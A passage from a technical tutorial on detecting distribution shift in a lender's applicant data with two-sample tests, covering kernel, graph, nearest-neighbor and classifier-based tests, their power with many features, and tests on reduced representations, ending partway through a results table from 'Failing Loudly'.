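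A permutation test still controls the false alarm rate of the Wasserstein-1 distance, because the shuffled samples are just as sparse. But when paired applicants are far apart even without a shift, a small shift hardly changes the distance between them. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) used a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn divergence, to compare samples of 250 observations with up to 2,500 features. The Sinkhorn divergence was much worse than MMD at detecting a change in variance when there were many features.

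The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the difficult search and the slow convergence. It projects all applicants onto a random line, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averages the results over many lines. In the correlation example, the distance is zero along either feature's own axis. It is 0.30 along the diagonal on which income and loan size rise together and 0.55 along the other diagonal. The average over all directions is about 0.25, so the sliced distance detects a shift that separate tests of the two features would miss.

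This works less well with many features. If there are 300 and the relation between only two of them changes, those two account on average for 2/300 of a random line's squared length. The change is therefore almost invisible along most lines.

### Counting neighbors

Graph tests link each applicant to nearby ones in the pooled sample and check how often the links stay within one sample. The Friedman-Rafsky test uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everyone. It counts the links between a reference applicant and a current one, and an unusually low count suggests a shift. If nothing has changed, the expected count is 2nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sample sizes. With 100 applicants in each sample, that is 100 of the 199 links. If one sample contains the values 0 and 1 and the other contains 2 and 3, the tree is a chain of three links,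 and only the link from 1 to 2 joins the two samples. The other ways to split the four values into pairs give two or three such links.

Henze's test finds each applicant's nearest neighbors and counts how many come from the same sample as the applicant. Chari and Pachter used much the same measure to check whether groups of cells were mixed. The analyst has to choose the number of neighbors but not a kernel width.

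Henze's test almost completely failed to detect changes in variance in Zakharov and colleagues' simulations with many features. Suppose there are d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the reference distribution and 2 in the current one. The average squared distance is 2d between two reference applicants, 5d between a reference applicant and a current one, and 8d between two current ones. With many features, nearly all distances are close to these averages, so almost everyone's nearest neighbor is a reference applicant. Reference applicants therefore nearly always match their nearest neighbors, while current applicants almost never do. If the samples are the same size, about half of all applicants match, as we would expect with no shift.

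ASK-NN, the test that Zakharov and colleagues propose, counts matches only among the reference applicants. In this example, the count rises from about half of them to nearly all. ASK-NN was the best of the five tests at detecting increases in variance in the simulations, which did not include decreases. By the same reasoning, a decrease would make current applicants the nearest neighbors of nearly everyone, so the count would drop toward zero. ASK-NN reports a shift only when the count is high, so it would probably miss a decrease.

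MMD and Hotelling's T² (a multivariate t-test) had the most power to detect changes in the mean. When Zakharov and colleagues compared texts written by people and by GPT-4, ASK-NN's p-value formula did not always keep the false alarm rate at the intended level, a problem that a permutation test corrected.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Calculating MMD exactly means comparing every pair of applicants, so doubling the sample sizes quadruples the work. With 100,000 applicants in each sample, there are about 20 billion pairs. A full table of their similarities lists each pair twice and needs 320 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. A permutation test can reuse the table but must add up its entries again after each shuffle. Gao and Shao avoid shuffling by dividing the estimate of MMD² by its estimated standard deviation. They prove that the result is approximately normal when both the samples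 and the number of features are large.

Gretton and colleagues describe an estimate that takes time proportional to the sample size. It divides the data into small groups, each with two reference applicants and two current ones, estimates MMD² within each group, and averages the results. It needs very little memory, and it needs no shuffles because the average is approximately normal. But it ignores most of the pairs, so its standard deviation when nothing has changed is √n times that of the full estimate. In the correlation example with σ = 1, it would need 10,000 applicants per sample to match the 7.3 standard deviations that the full estimate achieves with 100. Both calculations involve about 20,000 similarities, so this method makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time is scarce.

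Random Fourier features are another way to estimate MMD² in linear time. The Gaussian kernel is the average of cos(w·(a − b)) over random vectors w, whose entries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/σ. The analyst draws D such vectors and calculates cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) for each applicant x and each vector. For each vector, the analyst then adds the squared difference between the two samples' mean cosines to the squared difference between their mean sines. The average of these sums over the D vectors approximates MMD².

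With D = 1,000 and 100,000 applicants in each sample, this takes 200 million pairs of cosines and sines instead of 20 billion similarities. The Epps-Singleton test for a single feature uses the same idea. The drawback is that a test with few random vectors can miss a difference that the exact kernel would detect.

Counting neighbors by brute force also requires the distance between every pair of points, but it can use less memory. When Zakharov and colleagues timed these methods on a graphics processor, MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence ran out of memory at sample sizes that the neighbor tests could handle.

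### Which distance detects which shift

In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on 100 normally distributed features. One was the KS test on each feature with a Bonferroni correction. The other three used MMD, Wasserstein-1 distance and a nearest-neighbor estimate of KL divergence.

To save time, they divided the training, reference and current data into 50 batches of 100 observations each. They measured the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a current batch, then used a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differed on average. When nothing has changed, both distances have the same upward bias, so the bias cancels out when they are compared. The table shows how often each method detected three small shifts that each affected all 100 features.

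| Shift | KS | MMD | Wasserstein-1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 0.03 standard deviations | 87% | 48% | 7% | 3% |
| Variances rise by 1% | 2% | 7% | 84% | 54% |
| Correlations rise from 0 to 0.06 | 5% | 45% | 6% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues give the current mean as 1 instead of 0 for the second and third shifts. This must be a misprint, because the KS test would always detect such a large change in the mean.

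Wasserstein-1 gives these results because the batches are sparse. With 100 observations in 100 dimensions, it mostly reflects the typical distance between two applicants, which is about √200, or 14.14. The rise in variance increases this distance by about 0.035, but the rise in the means increases it by only 0.003. The change in correlation leaves the average squared distance at 200. Wasserstein-1 would probably detect a change in the means better with fewer features.

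In another experiment, Tan and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation instead of the same amount of data. The KS test could then use sets of 87,900 observations, and it detected every change in the means, even one of 0.01 standard deviations. But it detected correlations of 0.05 to 0.08 at most 9% of the time.

In the same experiment, permutation tests without batches usually did worse than batched ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that batching is better, but the budget limited the MMD permutation test to sets of 100 observations, while the batched test had 10,000. If both tests could use the same data, MMD would normally do better without batches, because splitting the data into 50 batches makes the estimate about seven times as noisy.

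No method did best on all three shifts, so Tan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to combine the four p-values. They trained it on 170 simulated comparisons in which they knew whether there had been a shift. The network gave the right answer in 71% of new simulations, compared with 58% for KL, the best single method. However, its false alarm rate was 9%, compared with 4% for KL. The new simulations also contained the same kinds and sizes of shift as the training data. To use this approach, a lender would need a similar record of past shifts, and future shifts would have to resemble them.

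## Can a model trained to tell old data from new serve as a test?

MMD and the energy distance require the analyst to decide beforehand what makes two applicants similar. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into groups, can instead learn from the data which features separate the reference sample from the current one. If it does better than chance at sorting applicants who were not in its training data, the distribution has probably changed.

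### The test step by step

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Label every reference case 0 and every current case 1.
2. Shuffle the cases and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a case is current.
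4. Score the held-out cases, count those above 0.5 as "current", and compute the share that the classifier gets right.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

Suppose the held-out part has 100 reference and 100 current applicants, and the classifier gets 116 of the 200 right, or 58%. With no shift, the expected accuracy is 50% and the standard error is √(0.25/200), or 3.54 percentage points. The result is 2.26 standard errors above chance, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.012 (0.014 by an exact binomial calculation). To reject the hypothesis of no shift at the 0.05 level, the lender would need at least 113 correct answers.

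*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) notes that the variance of the accuracy on N balanced held-out cases is at most 1/(4N), and the test here uses that upper bound. If the classifier labels far more or far fewer than half of the cases "current", the true standard error is smaller than this bound implies, so the test is slightly conservative.

### The link to total variation

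Let A be the set of profiles that a classifier labels "current". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two samples, is

½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)]

Total variation (TV) is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2. In the earlier example with three income bands, total variation was 0.1, so no classifier can exceed 55%. Labeling the high band "current" and the other two "reference" reaches 55%.

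High accuracy therefore puts a lower bound on the total variation distance. If the true accuracy is 58%, the distance is at least 0.16. Allowing for sampling error, the lender can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above about 52.3%, so the distance is at least about 0.045.

A poor result puts no upper bound on the distance, because the classifier may be weak. In the earlier example, income and loan size are independent in the reference distribution but have a correlation of 0.9 in the current one. Total variation is about 0.51, so the best possible classifier is right about 76% of the time. A logistic regression on the two features stays near 50% however large the samples are, because it can detect a shift only if some weighted sum of the features is higher on average in one sample, and the averages have not changed. A random forest, or a logistic regression that also includes the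 product of the two features, would detect the shift.

### Held-out data, unequal samples and giveaway columns

Accuracy on the training data is not evidence of a shift. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each case the label of the most similar training case, so it labels every training case correctly, provided no two are identical. The analyst can tune the classifier on the training part, but must not use the held-out part to choose between classifiers.

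Duplicates can let training data leak into the held-out part. Suppose every customer appears twice in the same sample, perhaps after applying for two loans on one day. After an even split, about half of the held-out records have a duplicate in the training part. A nearest-neighbor classifier gets all of those right and half of the others, so its accuracy is about 75% even with no shift. Shuffling individual records does not solve this, because it separates the duplicates. The lender has to keep each customer's records together, both in the split and in any shuffles.

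Unequal sample sizes make raw accuracy misleading. If 90% of the cases are reference cases, a classifier that labels everyone "reference" is right 90% of the time, even without a shift. Comparing its accuracy with 90% instead of 50% prevents this false alarm but can miss a real shift. A well-trained classifier labels a profile "current" only if the profile is more than nine times as common in Q as in P. In the three-band example the highest ratio is 1.5, so the classifier labels everyone "reference" and its accuracy stays at 90% despite the shift.

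Balanced accuracy has a chance level of 50% whatever the sample sizes, but its standard error depends largely on the smaller sample. With 10,000 reference and 50 current applicants in the held-out part, the standard error is 3.54 percentage points, the same as with 100 of each. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, make better use of a large reference sample. They divide it into blocks about as large as the current sample, train one classifier per block, test all the classifiers on the same held-out cases and combine the p-values. The p-values are dependent because the classifiers share the current training cases and the held-out cases, but Zhou and Yu prove that the p-values are exchangeable when nothing has changed, so they can be combined validly. In their simulations, this method usually had more power than competing tests when the sample sizes were very unequal.

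A column that reveals the date or source of a record makes the test useless. Suppose the table includes an application number that rises with each new application. A decision tree can then classify every held-out case correctly by checking whether the number is above a certain value. The test correctly detects a change in this column's distribution, but that distribution changes every month, and the lender's default model does not use the column. The column also hides other shifts, because no other feature can improve on perfect accuracy.

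Some giveaways are harder to spot. A new version of the lender's software might record incomes to the cent instead of the dollar, which is harmless. Or it might code missing values as −1 instead of leaving them blank, which could matter a great deal if the default model treats −1 as an income. The lender should therefore give the classifier only the features that the default model uses, in the form it receives them, and find out which column is responsible if accuracy is near 100%.

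### Accuracy, AUC and average scores

Accuracy treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses the order of the scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen current case has a higher score than a randomly chosen reference case, with ties counting as half. With no shift, it averages 0.5. A third option is to compare the two samples' average scores.

The difference can be large. Suppose the scores in the worked example, after a suitable transformation, are normally distributed with the same spread in both samples. An accuracy of 58% then corresponds to the following values.

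| Statistic | Value | Standard errors above the no-shift value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 2.26 |
| AUC | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| Difference in average score | 0.40 standard deviations | 2.86 |

To detect small shifts of this kind with the same power, a test based on accuracy needs 57% more held-out cases than one based on the average score, and a test based on AUC needs only 5% more.

AUC also does not depend on the 0.5 cut-off. In the three-band example with 90% reference cases, every score is below 0.15, but high earners still have the highest scores and low earners the lowest. The AUC is therefore 0.565, although the accuracy gives no sign of a shift. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) likewise notes that the power of its version of the test depends on how well the classifier ranks the cases, not on its accuracy at a cut-off.

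*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) cites bounds that relate the best possible classifier's AUC to total variation (TV). The paper appears to define TV without the factor of ½. With that factor, AUC − 0.5 lies between TV/2 and TV. In the three-band example, AUC − 0.5 is 0.065, which is within the resulting range of 0.05 to 0.1.

There is a theoretical reason to keep the scores. If s(x) is the true probability that a case with features x is current, then

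s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = (m/n) · q(x)/p(x)

where n and m are the numbers of reference and current cases. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the basis of the most powerful test between two known distributions. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses this relation to build a test that approximates the most powerful one, which a test based on accuracy does only indirectly.

### What the theory says about power

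Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the accuracy test. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the level is 0.05, the power with N held-out cases is

Φ( (ε√N − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 200 held-out cases, the power is 73% for a true accuracy of 58% and 41% for 55%. To reach 80%, the lender would need about 240 held-out cases in the first situation, 620 in the second and 15,500 for a true accuracy of 51%.

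The formula also shows the trade-off in step 2, where more training data usually raises ε but leaves fewer cases for N. A flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but needs more training data.

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed amount, the power of the test approaches 100% as the samples grow, even if the number of features grows too. This holds whether the analyst sets the threshold with the normal approximation or with permutations. The analyst can permute only the held-out labels, which takes less computation, or permute all the labels and retrain the classifier each time.

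Kim and colleagues also compared the accuracy test with Hotelling's T² and related tests on normally distributed data in which only the means differ. They used linear classifiers and let the number of features grow in proportion to the sample size. The power formulas differed only by a constant, which gives the accuracy test an efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, so it needs about 1.8 times as much data for the same power. The loss is smaller when the data have heavier tails.

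Kim and colleagues recommend a specialized test when data are scarce and the analyst can say what kind of difference to expect. They recommend a classifier when data are plentiful or highly structured, like images, and the possible differences are hard to specify. For example, a lender who worries only about falling incomes should test the mean income, while one with 300 features and no particular suspicion has more to gain from a classifier.

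### Learning the kernel

The kernel in an MMD test can also come from training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(a), φ(b)) + ε] · g(a, b)

Here φ is a neural network that turns an applicant's features into a new vector, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those vectors, and g is a Gaussian kernel on the original features. The small constant ε, unrelated to the one in the power formula, keeps the kernel characteristic even if φ discards information. φ lets the kernel measure similarity differently in different regions, which would help with the earlier mix of households and companies, where a single width was too wide for the households.

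Training adjusts the network, the widths and ε to maximize the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation. In large samples, maximizing this ratio approximately maximizes the test's power. The analyst then fixes the kernel and runs a permutation test on the held-out data.

Liu and colleagues show that classifier tests are almost special cases of MMD with a deep kernel. If f(x) is a classifier's output, positive for one sample and negative for the other, the kernel f(a)f(b) makes MMD equal to the difference between the average outputs. A kernel that equals ¼ when both outputs are positive, and 0 otherwise, makes MMD equal to how far the accuracy is from 50%. The more general deep kernel has an advantage over both because it fixes only the measure of similarity and still fits the witness function to the held-out data, while a classifier test applies a fixed rule to that data.

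The table shows how often four tests detected a difference at the 0.05 level. All four used one part of the data for training and another for testing.

| Samples compared | Accuracy | Average score | Gaussian kernel, learned width | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, 3,000 of each | 25.7% | 39.9% | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| The same, 5,000 of each | 59.2% | 44.7% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
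| Real and computer-generated digits, 400 of each | 64.6% | 70.6% | 36.3% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs, about 1,000 of each | 45.2% | 52.9% | 31.6% | 74.4% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of test images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its creators had tried a classifier test, which found no significant difference between the old and new images. The deep kernel's advantage is large for images and small for the collisions, which have only four features. The second row also shows that the average score can do worse than accuracy.

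The training objective matters as much as the kernel. Across four problems, Liu and colleagues' deep kernel had an average power of 76% when they trained it to maximize power, but only 60% when they trained the same network as a classifier. An ordinary classifier averaged 66%.

### The cost of splitting the data

Holding out half of the data multiplies the standard error by √2, so a difference that would be 2.8 standard errors in the full data is only about 2 in half of it. An even split may also be wasteful in large samples. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the power of their test that is highest when the training part grows roughly in proportion to N^(3/4), where N is now the total sample size. With 100 times as much data, the training part should then be only about 32 times as large.

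With a single random split, the p-value also depends on which split was drawn. The analyst can instead run the test on several splits and report twice the average p-value, rather than the smallest one. Doubling the average gives a valid p-value however the tests depend on one another.

Cross-fitting uses every case for both training and testing. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four, and averages the five results. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) finds that cross-fitting is among the most powerful ways to split data and that a single split gives the most variable estimates.

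Cross-fitting trains the five classifiers on overlapping data, so the usual standard error may be wrong. Chen and Lei prove that a normal approximation still works for the AUC if the classifier is stable, meaning that replacing one training record changes its scores by less than about 1/√n. They developed this result for a different task, checking a classifier's predicted probabilities against real outcomes. A permutation test that repeats the whole procedure after each shuffle doesn't require stability, but with five parts and 999 shuffles it requires training 5,000 classifiers.

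With a permutation test, the analyst can train and score the classifier on the same data, because the classifiers trained on shuffled labels overfit too. In Kim and colleagues' simulations with 200 features and 200 cases per sample, this was slightly less powerful than splitting the data into training and test sets. They report that it tends to be more powerful than splitting when there are few features or the samples are small.

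Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, use the full sample both to choose a kernel and to run the test, with a threshold that accounts for the choice. Their test had more power than splitting the data in any proportion. But *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out that the method works only for certain kernels and needs a less accurate, streaming estimate of MMD. In that paper's experiments, splitting was much more powerful. It proposes doing most of the kernel's training on related problems, so that training needs only a few of the new cases. A lender could use comparisons between earlier months as the related problems.

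Another solution is to learn nothing. MMDAgg does this by combining fixed kernels. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, instead blend every reference case r with every current case c:

(1 − t) r + t c + noise

At t = 0.25 the blend is three parts reference to one part current, and at t = 0.75 it is one part reference to three parts current. The two sets of blends have the same distribution if P = Q, so the test measures the JS divergence between them and sets the threshold by permutation. The test combines several amounts of noise without splitting the data and keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size. In experiments it matched or outperformed leading kernel tests.

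Avoiding the split does not guarantee more power, however, as Zhou and colleagues found when DUAL, which splits the data, outperformed MMDAgg.

### Finding the most shifted cases and features

After the test rejects the null hypothesis, the lender can sort the held-out applicants by score and examine the highest-scoring ones. With samples of equal size, the formula for s(x) implies that a profile scoring 0.9 is about nine times as common among current applicants as among past ones. This ranking differs from a search for outliers because an odd profile that is equally rare in both samples scores 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues found the MNIST sixes by looking at the most confidently classified images.

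An applicant can rank high and still resemble past applicants. In the three-band example with equal samples, the highest score is 0.6, and two in five applicants with that score come from the reference sample. Some applicants will rank highest even when nothing has changed. Kim, Lee and Lei (2019), in *Global and local two-sample tests via regression*, estimate the same probability s(x) by regression and test for differences at particular profiles as well as overall.

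To see which features separate the samples, the lender can shuffle one feature at a time among the held-out applicants and measure how far the accuracy falls. In the correlation example, shuffling either income or loan size reduces the best classifier's accuracy from 76% to 50%, although separate plots of the two features show no change. The method can miss a shifted feature when another feature carries the same information. If the table contains both monthly and annual income, shuffling one may barely lower the accuracy because the classifier can still use the other, so the lender should shuffle such features together.

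## Why do tests weaken as features multiply, and does reducing the dimension help?

Suppose the average income of a lender's applicants rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes. With ten independent features and 100 applicants in each sample, an MMD test almost always detects the shift. With 1,000 features, it detects it only about 30% of the time, because the other 999 features add random variation to every comparison without adding any evidence of the shift.

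### Accurate estimates, weak tests

MMD had a reputation for working well with many features, partly because the error in estimating MMD² shrinks as 1/√n regardless of d. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues argued in 2014 that this reputation came from confusing estimation with testing. A test has to distinguish MMD² from zero, and an accurate estimate is little help if MMD² becomes tiny.

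They worked out how fast MMD² shrinks for normal distributions that differ only in their means. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1, δ is the vector of differences between the means, and the Gaussian kernel has width σ, then

MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (σ² (1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1))

The median heuristic sets σ² to about 2d, which makes MMD² about 0.3‖δ‖²/d. The standard deviation of the estimate with no shift falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d. Ten times as many features therefore divide MMD² by ten but the noise by only about three. The table applies this to the income example. The last column covers separate tests of each feature's mean with a Bonferroni correction.

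| Features | MMD² | Power of MMD | Power of separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 0.0030 | 90% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.00030 | 30% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.000030 | 10% | 99% |

The rise in income is 7.1 standard errors, so testing each feature separately would detect it even with 10,000 features, where the Bonferroni correction requires only about 4.6. Having many features therefore doesn't weaken every test, but it does weaken those that add up differences over all features when only a few have changed.

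### Fair alternatives

In a simulation, power can rise, fall or stay level as features are added, depending on how the shift is extended to the new features. Suppose that with one feature the mean moves from 0 to 1. With d features, the analyst could shift the mean of just one feature, giving (1, 0, …, 0), or of all of them, giving (1, 1, …, 1). Reddi and colleagues point out that earlier papers had made both choices without justifying either. Power fell quickly with d in the papers that shifted one mean, and only slowly in those that shifted them all.

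They propose holding the KL divergence fixed as d grows, and call such shifts "fair" alternatives. For normal distributions with standard deviations of 1, KL is ½‖δ‖², where δ is the difference in means. Moving the mean from 0 to (1, 0, …, 0) keeps KL at ½ for any number of features, while moving it to (1, 1, …, 1) raises KL to d/2. With 100 features that is 50, so a single new applicant is typically e⁵⁰ times as probable under one distribution as under the other. The shift is then far easier to detect, and a test whose power only stays the same leaves most of the evidence unused.

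In their simulations, MMD lost power against fair alternatives as d grew, at every kernel width they tried. This happened both when one feature's mean changed and when one feature's variance changed from 1 to 4. A change in variance is harder to detect because MMD² then shrinks in proportion to 1/d² instead of 1/d, even at a well-chosen width. Using an unbiased estimate of MMD² instead of a biased one made no visible difference.

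Fair alternatives, which keep the total evidence fixed as features are added, are like a lender adding irrelevant columns to a table. But a recession that lowers incomes will also change savings and debts, so new columns may add evidence, and a test can have more power on a wider table than on a narrow one. The simulations show how inefficiently MMD uses a fixed amount of evidence, but they don't imply that power will fall whenever a table gains columns.

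### The median heuristic with many features

For normal distributions with different means, the median heuristic gave the highest power among the kernel widths that Reddi and colleagues tried. Much narrower kernels did badly because MMD² then shrinks exponentially with the dimension d.

The median heuristic did worse when a Laplace kernel was used to compare Laplace distributions, where widths proportional to d or d² gave the test more power. This is because the Laplace kernel in the proof uses the sum of the absolute differences between two observations' coordinates, which grows in proportion to d. The median heuristic uses the straight-line distance, which grows only in proportion to √d, so the kernel ends up far too narrow. Taking the median of the same distance that the kernel uses would give a width of the right order.

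Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, derived an exact large-sample formula for the fast version of MMD, which compares only a small share of the pairs. With n observations in each sample, features with a standard deviation of 1 and a level of 0.05, the power against a change in the means is

Φ( √n ‖δ‖² / √(8d + 8‖δ‖²) − 1.645 )

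Any kernel width of order √d or more gives the same power against this kind of shift, so the median heuristic is a safe choice for it.

According to the formula, the fast version needs about 5,000 applicants per sample with 100 features, and about 50,000 with 1,000, to detect the rise in income 80% of the time. The full estimate needs only about 80 and 230, because its required sample size grows with √d instead of d.

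### Why distances become uninformative

If d independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two applicants averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With two features, the average and the standard deviation are both 4, so some pairs are very close and others far apart. With 2,500 features, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 141, less than 3% of the average, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

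Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out how this affects MMD. When squared distances vary so little, the curve that turns them into similarities is almost a straight line over the range that matters. If it were exactly straight, MMD² would be proportional to the squared distance between the two means, and every other difference would cancel out. A change in total variance still has an effect, because it moves the average distance within one sample to a different part of the curve. Changes in correlation affect MMD² only through the curve's slight bend, and differences in skewness only through even smaller corrections.

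Their results give the size of the effect when only variances or correlations differ and the total variance stays the same. For a Gaussian kernel, samples of equal size and nearly independent features with a standard deviation of 1, MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate is about

n S / (2σ² √(8d))

where S is the sum of the squared changes in all entries of the covariance matrix. In the earlier example, the correlation between income and loan size rose from 0 to 0.9, so S = 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. With only those two features, the median heuristic and 100 applicants in each sample, MMD² was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the table also contains 298 features that have not changed, the figure drops to 0.003, and the lender would need roughly 90,000 applicants per sample to detect the shift reliably. Testing all 44,850 correlations one at a time with a Bonferroni correction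 would almost certainly detect it with 100.

A narrower kernel helps here, because halving σ² doubles the ratio as long as σ² remains proportional to d. In Yan and Zhang's simulations with 800 features and a change in covariances, power rose as the kernel narrowed. At one fixed width, the Gaussian kernel had the most power and the energy distance the least. When only the means differed, neither the choice of kernel nor its width affected power. The median heuristic is therefore a reasonable default for detecting changes in the mean, but the kernel it gives tends to be too wide for detecting changes in correlation.

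### Which differences stay detectable

How much MMD can detect depends on how the total sample size, n + m, grows relative to d. The table gives Yan and Zhang's main results, and its last column shows the corresponding power of d for 300 features. The results are growth rates, not exact sample sizes, so that column indicates only the rough scale.

| If n + m grows more slowly than | MMD mainly detects differences in | Value for 300 features |
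|---|---|---|
| √d | Means and total variance | 17 |
| d^(3/2) | Means, variances and covariances | 5,200 |
| d^(7/2) | The first four moments, which include skewness and heaviness of tails | 470 million |

They checked the middle row by simulation. One sample had 50 independent features from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other had 50 from a Poisson distribution (a distribution of counts) with the same mean and variance. When the samples were small compared with 50^(3/2), or about 350, MMD rejected hardly more often than it would have with no shift.

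A plot of any one feature would have shown this difference, because Poisson values are whole numbers. Separate KS tests on each feature would also have detected it. The largest gap between the two cumulative curves is 0.24 for every feature, which exceeds 0.21, the Bonferroni critical value for 50 tests with 177 observations in each sample.

Gao and Shao give conditions under which the power of their test approaches 100%. If ‖δ‖² or the change in total variance grows in proportion to d, power approaches 100% however fast d grows. Smaller differences in means or variances may require d to grow more slowly than the sample size. For differences in covariances alone, the limit on d lies between the cube root of the sample size and the sample size, depending on how large the differences are. These conditions are sufficient, but the test may work without them.

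Gao and Shao compare these conditions with Zhu and Shao's proof, mentioned earlier. The same kind of change in covariances can leave an MMD permutation test with no power when features far outnumber observations, and give Gao and Shao's test nearly full power when observations far outnumber features. The lender therefore can't judge an MMD test from its sample size alone.

### Nearest neighbors with 2,500 features

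A test can also fail when the evidence is overwhelming. In the simulations mentioned earlier, Zakharov and colleagues used 250 observations in each sample and up to 2,500 features. When they changed the mean, they kept ‖δ‖ fixed as d grew, which makes the alternatives fair. To change the spread, they multiplied every feature's standard deviation by the same factor, up to 10, so KL grew in proportion to d.

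If the factor is 2 and there are 2,500 features, the KL divergence from the current distribution to the reference one is about 2,000. One new applicant would be enough to detect the shift, because the squared features of a reference applicant add up to about 2,500, give or take 71, while those of a current applicant add up to about 10,000.

Henze's symmetric nearest-neighbor test still lost almost all its power, because extra matches in the reference sample cancel out missing ones in the current sample. ASK-NN avoids this and kept high power at all dimensions. MMD came second, as expected when the total variance changes.

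### Testing on a representation

Instead of comparing all the features, an analyst can compare a representation, a shorter vector calculated from them. Four kinds are common:

- PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
- A random projection multiplies the features by a table of random weights, often mostly zeros. It needs no training.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. The compressed version is the representation. An untrained autoencoder has random weights and works as a nonlinear random projection.
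- The deployed model's own outputs can also serve as a representation. For a lender this is one predicted probability of default, and for a model that recognizes digits it is ten probabilities.

Any of these can discard the shift. If a credit score depends only on debt minus income, and both rise by $5,000 for everyone, no test on the score will detect the change. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade detection. That may be too optimistic for the deployed model's outputs, which stay the same when the only change is in a feature the model ignores.

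Reducing the dimension can't increase the total variation or KL divergence between two distributions, just as merging bins can't, so it helps only if it removes more noise than evidence. For a change δ in the means of d independent features with equal variances, the ratio of MMD² to its noise is proportional to ‖δ‖²/√d. Reducing d features to k therefore improves this ratio only if the representation keeps more than √(k/d) of ‖δ‖². For a reduction from 3,072 features to 32, the threshold is about 10%. A random projection keeps only k/d on average, or about 1%, which lowers the ratio to about a tenth of its original value. PCA may do much better or worse than a random projection, depending on whether the shift lies in the high-variance directions.

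If a lender's model flags defaulters and repayers as risky at different rates, any change in the default rate under label shift must change the model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues take this guarantee from earlier work by Lipton, Wang and Smola. For example, suppose the model flags 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. If the default rate doubles from 12.5% to 25%, the share of applicants flagged rises from 25% to 30%. With more than two outcomes, the confusion matrix, which tabulates predicted against actual outcomes, must have an inverse for the guarantee to hold. There is no such guarantee for covariate shift.

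If the lender uses the training data as the reference sample, its model's outputs can differ between the samples even when nothing has changed, because a model is usually more confident about the cases it was trained on than about new ones from the same distribution. An autoencoder can cause the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues avoid it by fitting every representation on training data and comparing separate validation data with the current sample.

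### *Failing Loudly*

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, is the main early comparison of representations for detecting shifts. It used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 784 and 3,072 values per image and ten classes each. The researchers applied ten kinds of shift to the test images, changing 10%, 50% or 100% of the affected images, and repeated the experiments on five random splits. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 current images against the validation data at the 0.05 significance level, but used at most 1,000 images for MMD because it requires so much computation.

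The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected. PCA, random projection and the autoencoders each reduced each image to 32 numbers. The KS tests used a Bonferroni correction. The domain classifier is a classifier two-sample test that held out half of the data.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
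| PCA, KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection, KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Model's class probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted class, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
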